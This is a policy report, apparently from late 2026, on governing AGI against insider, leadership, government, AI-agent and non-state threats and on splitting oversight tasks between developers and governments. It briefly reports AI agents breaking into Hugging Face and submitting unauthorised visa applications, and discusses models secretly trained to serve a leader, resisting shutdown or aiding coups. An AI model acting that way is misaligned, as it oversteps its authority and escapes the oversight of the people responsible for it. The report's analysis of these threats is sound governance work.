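# Governing AGI against insiders, non-state actors and other threats, and dividing the work between governments and AI developers

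## The threats that chip controls and cybersecurity leave open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though researchers disagree about the exact threshold. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) leaves the definition to each contributor, but its editors found that most definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above the human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. Experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also regarded the concept as contested. They tied the dangers to gradual improvements in abilities such as reasoning and autonomy, rather than to a single milestone. If they are right, governments have no reason to wait for an agreed date of arrival before they plan.

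A small number of companies, called frontier developers or labs, train the most capable AI models. Governing AGI means shaping what these companies and everyone who uses their systems may do. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* includes norms, laws, internal processes and institutions among the means, and lists lab staff, chip suppliers, states and standard-setting bodies among those who can use them. Two of the means, chip controls and cybersecurity, apply to things that someone can count or lock up, namely the chips that run AI and the computer files that hold a finished model. It is harder to decide what remains to govern once both are under control, and who should do it.

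### What the two measures can stop

Modern AI models are neural networks, layers of connected nodes that pass information to one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that each connection has a strength, called a weight, and that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who copies them can run it. Copying them costs almost nothing compared with building a leading system from scratch, which the report estimates now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

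Compute governance controls access to "compute", the field's shorthand for specialised chips and the software and data centres around them. Developers need compute to train a model and to run it. A government can therefore slow a rival state by refusing to sell it advanced chips, as the United States has done with China, under changing rules, since 2022. A state short of chips struggles both to train a frontier model and to use one at scale. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Even a state that had stolen the model would need a great deal of hardware to run that many digital workers.

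Governments can also use compute to decide whom to regulate, but any threshold has to be updated over time. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned in their statement on it that this threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed but may cover hundreds within a few years. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

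The second measure guards against copying a model, which costs less than building one. The same chapter describes what this involves. The chapter is part of a code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act, and which the European Commission describes as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs up keeps a register of every device that stores the weights of its unreleased models. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into memory that does not keep them. It limits how fast data can leave the systems with access to the weights, restricts who may enter the data centre, and reviews at least every six months which people and programs still need access.

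The drafters had an outside attacker in mind. Their glossary describes a non-state team about as strong as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months to spend, a budget of up to one million euros, serious attack infrastructure already in place, and no initial access to the target. The measures above should help a good deal against such a team. But this description leaves out several of the people and systems that could do the most harm, because they start with access.

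Chip controls and cybersecurity measures are both unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights still had to be designed and built. The paper also concluded that no company can handle the state attackers that labs face on its own. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell security testing or monitoring of AI agents, so their long list of needs should be read with some caution. Even so, it is generous to assume that both measures work.

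### Five threats that remain

Even on the generous assumption that every advanced chip goes to an approved buyer and no intruder ever breaks into a developer's systems, five threats remain. In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or plans, including the developer's leaders. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist cell or a lone attacker.

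| Actor | Act | Why chip controls do not stop it | Why firewalls do not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee or contractor, perhaps in the pay of a foreign state | Steals the weights or sabotages the training of a model | The developer bought its chips lawfully, and a thief takes the product of those chips | The employee has a login and a legitimate reason to use it |
| The head of a developer | Turns the system to private ends, for example by having it trained to serve one person secretly | The leader decides what the company's chips do | The leader can order a change to the access rules |
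| A government | Uses the system against its own citizens, its opponents or the law | Governments write the chip rules and can supply themselves | The government gets access by contract or by legal order |
| An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little supervision | Exceeds the authority that people gave it | The agent runs on the developer's own hardware | The agent works inside the network, with permissions that staff granted |
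| A non-state actor | Uses a released model to commit fraud, attack computers or build a weapon | Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one | The developer has published the weights or sells access to them |

The third and fourth columns need some qualification. Chip controls can hinder a foreign government that wants to misuse AI but lacks the hardware, so the government row chiefly concerns states that already have chips, including the one that administers the controls. Good security practice also gives some protection against insiders, because a company that lets only a few people access the weights has fewer potential thieves. But firewalls are basically designed to tell authorised users from unauthorised ones, and four of the five actors are authorised.

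The threats in these rows can also make one another worse. An employee who posts stolen weights on the internet has in effect released the model to every gang and lone attacker in the last row. A leader who wants to act without the staff's knowledge will find AI agents more convenient than people. This second combination is why people worry about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the officials and soldiers it would otherwise have to persuade.

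Sabotage is also a threat, though discussions of security tend to concentrate on theft. Someone who can alter the training data can change how the finished model behaves without taking the weights off the premises, so an alarm on outgoing data would not detect it. The EU chapter therefore calls for developers to check their training data for signs of tampering, which is a different kind of control from encryption.

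The threat from non-state actors depends heavily on how a developer releases its model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model, that users can more easily remove its safeguards, and that misuse happens where nobody is monitoring. These models also have real benefits, particularly for researchers and companies with little money. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, it can watch for abuse and close accounts, though users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

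How much harm would follow is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would do so. Mitre warns that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes non-experts through the steps of making a weapon. He grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but adds that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers too. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries less about the contest between great powers than about the possibility that individuals and small groups will gain biological, chemical and radiological weapons, along with the means to undermine a society from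 within. He argues that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because no one could test such a strike and the defender has too many ways to hide or disperse its forces. If Fearon is right, a policy aimed mainly at keeping chips from rival states leaves others to deal with the larger danger.

### What the published lists of risks leave out

A government that divides up the work will probably start from one of several official and semi-official lists of the dangers of advanced AI. Three prominent lists have the same gap.

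Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, names five national security problems. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables the victim's ability to retaliate. It might shift the balance of power towards whichever states adopt it best. It might empower non-experts to make dangerous weapons. It might become an independent actor that resists being turned off. The race towards it might also cause a war, since a state could strike first merely because it believed that a rival was about to gain the upper hand. The problem of non-experts matches the non-state row of the table, and that of independent AI matches the row on agents. The other three concern rivalry between states, where chip controls have most to offer. Mitre's list omits disloyal employees, self-serving chief executives and governments that turn AGI on their own people.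 He also observed, in his recorded summary of the testimony, that governments are not developing this technology themselves, which makes the omission of company leaders more striking.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their headings on malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons) cover the non-state row thoroughly. Their categories fit AI agents less well. They define "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which excludes an agent that goes beyond its instructions but loses its access the next day. That case is closer to their heading on reliability, where they observe that autonomous agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. Their summary mentions governments in connection with state-associated hackers, who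 already use AI in their operations. No heading deals with employees, heads of companies or a state's misuse of AI at home, and the two systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Concentration of power comes up in a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw but has no section of its own.

The EU code requires developers to consider four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. This list specifies kinds of harm but not who causes them. The drafters plainly had non-state attackers in mind, since two of the four risks refer to lower barriers for malicious actors, and loss of control covers the more extreme cases of AI agents misbehaving. The four risks don't mention employees, but the security appendix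 calls for background checks, training in recognising insider threats, and isolated environments from which a model cannot copy itself out.

That appendix comes closest of the three lists to the table, because it defines "insider threats" unusually widely, to include hostile acts by senior management and by AI models. But the measures that follow are suited to stopping a thief or a saboteur. A chief executive who tells the research team to train a model for his own purposes doesn't need to steal anything, and would pass a background check. Concentration of power appears elsewhere in the chapter, as one example in a long list that developers draw on when they look for further risks. Misuse by a government is not one of the four risks.

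Two of the three lists leave out the employee, and none properly covers the leader or the government. Their audiences may partly explain these gaps. Mitre was advising a legislature about foreign and military dangers, nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised Bengio and colleagues, and the EU code needs the signatures of the companies it covers. None of this shows that the missing threats are likelier than the listed ones. But a government that assigned duties from any of these lists would assign nobody to watch the people in charge.

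### Five tasks inside "responsibility"

People who argue about whether governments or developers should be responsible for AGI often have different jobs in mind. It helps to separate five: setting the standard, checking, stopping, responding to an incident, and paying for harm. The EU code, for example, already splits some of these between companies and a public office.

Setting the standard means deciding how much risk is acceptable and what precautions a developer must take. Under the code, each developer writes its own safety framework, which defines tiers of risk, describes the precautions for each, and estimates when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Public authorities prescribe what the framework must contain, but the developer sets and justifies most of the limits.

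The code calls for outside evaluators to check whether the developer meets the standard. They should have no financial or managerial ties to the company, and should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without outside evaluators, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty.

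Stopping is the power to refuse a release, halt a training run, cut off an agent or withdraw a product. For open-weight models, this power ends on the day of release, so whoever holds it has to use it before then, based on tests that may not predict what the model will do in the world.

Responding to an incident covers reporting, containment and repair. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as autonomous agents spread. If so, responding to them will be routine work that needs permanent staff. The code gives developers two days to file a first report on serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten on a death, and fifteen on serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns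 that its model was involved.

Paying for harm means compensating victims through the courts, insurance or public funds. A duty to report incidents does not establish who must pay, since the code's signatories agree that reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. To help prevent harm, Gekker and colleagues want public investment in security measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Taxpayers would then pay part of the cost of prevention.

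The right party to do these jobs may differ from one threat in the table to the next. A company's security team can lock out a suspected thief within minutes, but it would struggle to lock out the chief executive who appointed its head. A public agency could do so, but it answers to a government, and the table lists governments as a threat too.

Six public bodies come up repeatedly in proposals for sharing out the work:

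- CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) is a small centre in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence for the United States and helps protect its most sensitive government networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their systems.
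- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage, theft of trade secrets and computer crime in the United States.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests and studies advanced models, and has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the European Commission's drafting group noted.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives developers' safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports under the AI Act.

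## The first view: developers police themselves and the government advises

The least demanding way to divide the five tasks is to leave most of them to the developers. Each company decides how much risk to accept, tests its own models and hires its own auditors. Federal agencies share their expertise, examine a model if its developer offers it, and prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes. As of December 2026, this is roughly US government policy. President Trump has called it "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

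### Why leave it to the companies

Supporters of this view argue that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A company that trains a model can see the training data, the unreleased versions and the logs of what its agents did, while a regulator sees mostly what the company passes on. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) agrees that technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up, but it calls this situation insufficient. The developers' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in every task, but it doesn't settle who should make the final decisions.

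They also argue that rules written now will soon be out of date. The European Union's compute threshold is a fair example, since it may come to cover hundreds of models instead of a handful. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, as MeriTalk reported from an international summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A medical regulator would oversee medical AI and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banks, under rules they already know how to revise. This works less well for threats that belong to no sector, such as an agent that breaks out of a test at the company that built it.

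The argument that carries most weight in Washington is about China. In the preamble to his executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited the American lead in AI to the talent of the industry and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. He had cancelled a signing event for an earlier draft in May. Fortune (2026) reported his explanation, which was that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy in October, takes the same line. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

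The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule would delay a developer. A developer that had to wait six months for a licence could lose its advantage over a close rival, but a duty to report a break-in within a few days would delay it very little. Clayton's own task force is considering such a duty.

### Company safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of capability, are the oldest part of this system and predate the EU code. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own.

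The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a clear example of this design. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model counted as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff tested new models against these thresholds. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needed them during development. An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leaders, who made the decision and were overseen by a board committee.

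A framework like this places burdens only on models that show dangerous abilities, and the company can replace a test within weeks if it proves too easy. But the company would lose revenue from a bad result, and it also designs the test, grades it and can change the consequences. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

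That clause reflects a problem that the companies recognise. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident alarmed people inside the labs and that the labs wanted the government to step in. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted someone neutral to verify that everybody was slowing down together. Developers who ask for this have already moved partly away from the first view.

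### The June order: a month's notice, if the developer agrees

Trump's June order offers the government early access to some models. The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether somebody has moved it for political reasons.

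A developer may then ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. That release may come well before the public launch. The arrangement is mainly meant to give defenders a head start. The same order told the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry, where participants find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the repairs.

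Officials who find something alarming in those 30 days can warn the developer and start patching government systems. They cannot use the order to hold the model back, because section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The report also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and developers take part voluntarily under his own.

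The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so the framework would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Separate agreements, also voluntary, fill part of this gap. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let CAISI examine the capabilities and security of early versions of their models.

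### The White House Accord: four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the idea came out of a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

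The Accord fills one page. Crowell & Moring set out its four layers:

1. The company adopts internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work, and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
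4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

These layers resemble companies' financial controls and should catch some honest mistakes. A team convinced that its monitoring works may well reconsider when an auditor asks for proof. But the auditor's task is narrow. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed that auditors would assess whether systems work as their designers intended. A model that its designers had secretly built to serve the chief executive would therefore pass.

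The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring point out that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A purely private standard-setter could therefore face legal trouble that a public one would avoid.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Under the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before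 the deadline for the standards they will presumably audit against. The dates make it easier to see who has acted, but the report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the Accord as nonbinding.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the group that negotiated these dates, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

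The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Its members then had 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about advanced AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They have commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the Accord, while Michael is building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

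The Force's leaders have nevertheless used sterner language than the Accord's. They warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". A fairly minor case prompted the warning. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. If he recommends that and Congress agrees, one of the five tasks will no longer be voluntary.

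### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two state laws give the first view some legal force without setting a standard for how safe models must be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

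Some information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The definition of an incident leaves a gap, because the theft of model weights counts only once it has led to death or bodily injury. Until then, a developer does not have to report under that heading that a spy has stolen its best model.

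Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The law thus makes voluntary commitments enforceable but lets the company decide what to commit to. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Federal legislation could override both laws. A bipartisan draft bill from around the time of the June order would temporarily override certain state AI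 laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Without state disclosure laws, the first view would have very little legal backing specific to frontier AI.

### Who would do what

| Task | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each developer, with common standards to come from the signatories' meetings | Company frameworks and the Accord; state laws require publication |
| Checking | The developer's own team, board committee and hired auditor; federal agencies if the developer invites them | The Accord, the June order and agreements with CAISI |
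| Stopping | The developer | Its own framework |
| Responding to an incident | The developer, which reports to California and soon to New York | State law; a federal reporting system is under construction |
| Paying for harm | Whoever a court holds liable | Existing liability and consumer law |

The scheme deals best with AI agents that exceed their authority, which the Accord addresses directly. Developers also add safeguards against misuse by non-state actors, and in November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate cases against criminals, foreign states and others who misuse AI. The FBI is a member, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. But prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done, and a developer outside the Accord can still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

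Developers are left to handle their own dishonest employees, and nobody is responsible for dealing with a company that is unwilling to work with the government to protect its models. A security memo from June told defence and intelligence officials to develop protections against model theft with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

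The only check on the head of a company is the board committee, and its strength depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. No one is assigned to prevent misuse by the government. The Force answers to the president, and the classified tests are run by the NSA, which has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Even CAISI has lost some of its independence from the White House. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

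### What follows from a breach

Critics have made the same objection since the first international AI summit in 2023, when a group of participants wrote in an open letter that harms require "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures" (Fortune, 2024). A company that ignores the Accord breaks no law. It may lose the president's goodwill, but it keeps its right to train and sell models. Careful companies therefore bear costs that careless ones avoid, which the labs complained about in July.

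Clayton replies that the law already covers the harms. In remarks reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he points to consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department. He told another interviewer that if a company's product hacks a website, the company is responsible. Defenders could add that the FTC can pursue businesses that deceive their customers, so a public promise about safety carries some legal risk. They could also point out that Ferguson, who would bring such a case, helps to lead the Force.

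This reply is fairly strong for ordinary harms, where a victim can identify the product, prove the damage and sue a company that can afford to pay. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company faces the same bankruptcy whether the damage is ten times its value or a thousand times. Lawsuits also do little about dangerous conduct that happens to hurt nobody.

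Clayton's favourite comparisons also give his view little support. He says that the United States promoted aviation and safety together, and that he promoted both investment and investor protection when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. But American regulators certify an aircraft design before airlines may fly passengers in it. Under Clayton, the Commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits. Neither the Accord nor the June order gives anyone comparable powers over AI developers. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law.

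## The second view: private examiners under public supervision

The companies that signed the White House Accord choose their own auditors, and no public body decides who is fit for the job. Under the second view, the examiners are still private, but a public agency approves them, sets rules for their conduct and withdraws approval from those who break the rules. The examiners test the models and inspect the companies. American proposals often call such an examiner an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

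### The case for private examiners

Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and they increasingly work in the private sector. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and two co-writers call this talent the scarcest resource. A private examiner can pay closer to industry salaries than a government department can. The state then needs only enough experts to supervise the examiners, which should take fewer people than if it examined every model itself.

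Several examiners can also try different methods. Nguyen et al. warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that models outgrow the tests. If one agency adopted a single official test, developers would learn to pass it, and everyone relying on it would miss the same problems. With several examiners, one might test a model for dangerous skills while another reads the logs of what its agents did.

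Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* he doubts that a laissez-faire approach will work. He also opposes a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. He argues that a general-purpose technology creates so many kinds of risk that one body could hardly deal with them all. He adds that such an agency would face pressure from both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI, and would hold too much power over too basic a technology. He prefers a network of private organisations that inspect the biggest developers and check whether their claims about safeguards are true. His examples are METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, which already specialise in evaluating AI. CAISI and other agencies would still run the specialised tests for national security.

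A licensing agency would not have to cover every risk, which weakens the argument about scope. It could cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave fraud or medical errors to others. Ball's worry about power is harder to answer, because an official who can refuse a licence can also threaten to refuse it for political reasons.

The five tasks would be divided roughly as follows:

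| Task | Who does it | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developers write their own frameworks; a public agency decides what makes an examiner competent | California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria |
| Checking | A private examiner, usually at the developer's expense | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028; California leaves them optional |
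| Stopping | An agency or a court, relying partly on the examiner's findings | Proposed in federal drafts |
| Responding to an incident | The developer, with the examiner warning the agency of imminent danger | State laws cover the developer's reports; the examiner's warning is only a proposal |
| Paying for harm | Whoever a court holds liable, with audits as evidence | California law allows for this |

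### California approves examiners, and Illinois requires audits

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, which provides for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency is responsible for approving IVOs. An applicant must show its qualifications and explain which benchmarks and methods it intends to use. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the results.

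The agency must also work out how to suspend an IVO or end its approval. The grounds it has to consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters here because an examiner with access to several developers' unreleased models is a good target for spies, and its staff would also be potential insider threats.

SB 813 gives IVOs official recognition but very little power. No developer has to hire one, and the law gives an IVO no right to inspect anything. Each IVO sends an annual report to the agency and the Legislature, but the report covers its own methods, funding and governance. An IVO that discovered an alarming model would have no duty under SB 813 to tell anyone outside the company.

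CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill went further. Private organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped both ideas. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to submit to examination, but it would also have let them pay an examiner for some legal protection. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

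AB 1405 sets rules for auditors' conduct. According to the June 2026 summary on CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company if another interest would impair their objectivity. They may not punish their own staff for whistleblowing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An analysis by the California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405* (2025), estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

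In April, Virginia's governor approved a bill on a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 later, but *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation.

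Illinois has fewer rules on official approval but makes the audit compulsory. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated technical expertise in frontier model safety. It has a right to see what it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As in California, the developer pays and the fee cannot depend on the outcome. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the two sides may have no other financial interest in each other.

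The auditor's report describes where the developer has and has not complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but the public may never see much of the rest.

An Illinois audit has the same limit as California's SB 53, because the developer still decides what to promise in its framework. But the framework must address the risks of the developer's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so an auditor should look at what happens before release as well as after it.

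The two states' laws could work well together. A developer could meet its duty in Illinois by hiring an examiner that California had approved, and SB 813 directs the California agency to avoid duplicate audits where it can. But nothing requires a developer to choose an approved examiner.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Annual audits are too infrequent for models that change every few months. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded third-party evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

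An embedded evaluator can see whether engineers keep a safeguard switched on, while an annual auditor may see only the document that describes it. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. The arrangements also rest on pledges, so a company can still end one if it dislikes its evaluator's conclusions.

An examiner that charges nothing can still depend financially on the company it examines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated how they had behaved. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI gave METR the credits free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that METR's findings were biased, but an investigator is not very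 independent if it needs funding and a model from the company it is investigating.

### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

Anthropic has proposed a federal version of private examination, the draft AEGIS Act. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company showed it to congressional offices. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic issued in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would apply only to developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

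These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, so a slow evaluation would delay the warning.

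Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The judge could halt it only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Leaving them out seems a fair limit on an emergency power, but it would be a serious gap if the same bill blocked the states from acting.

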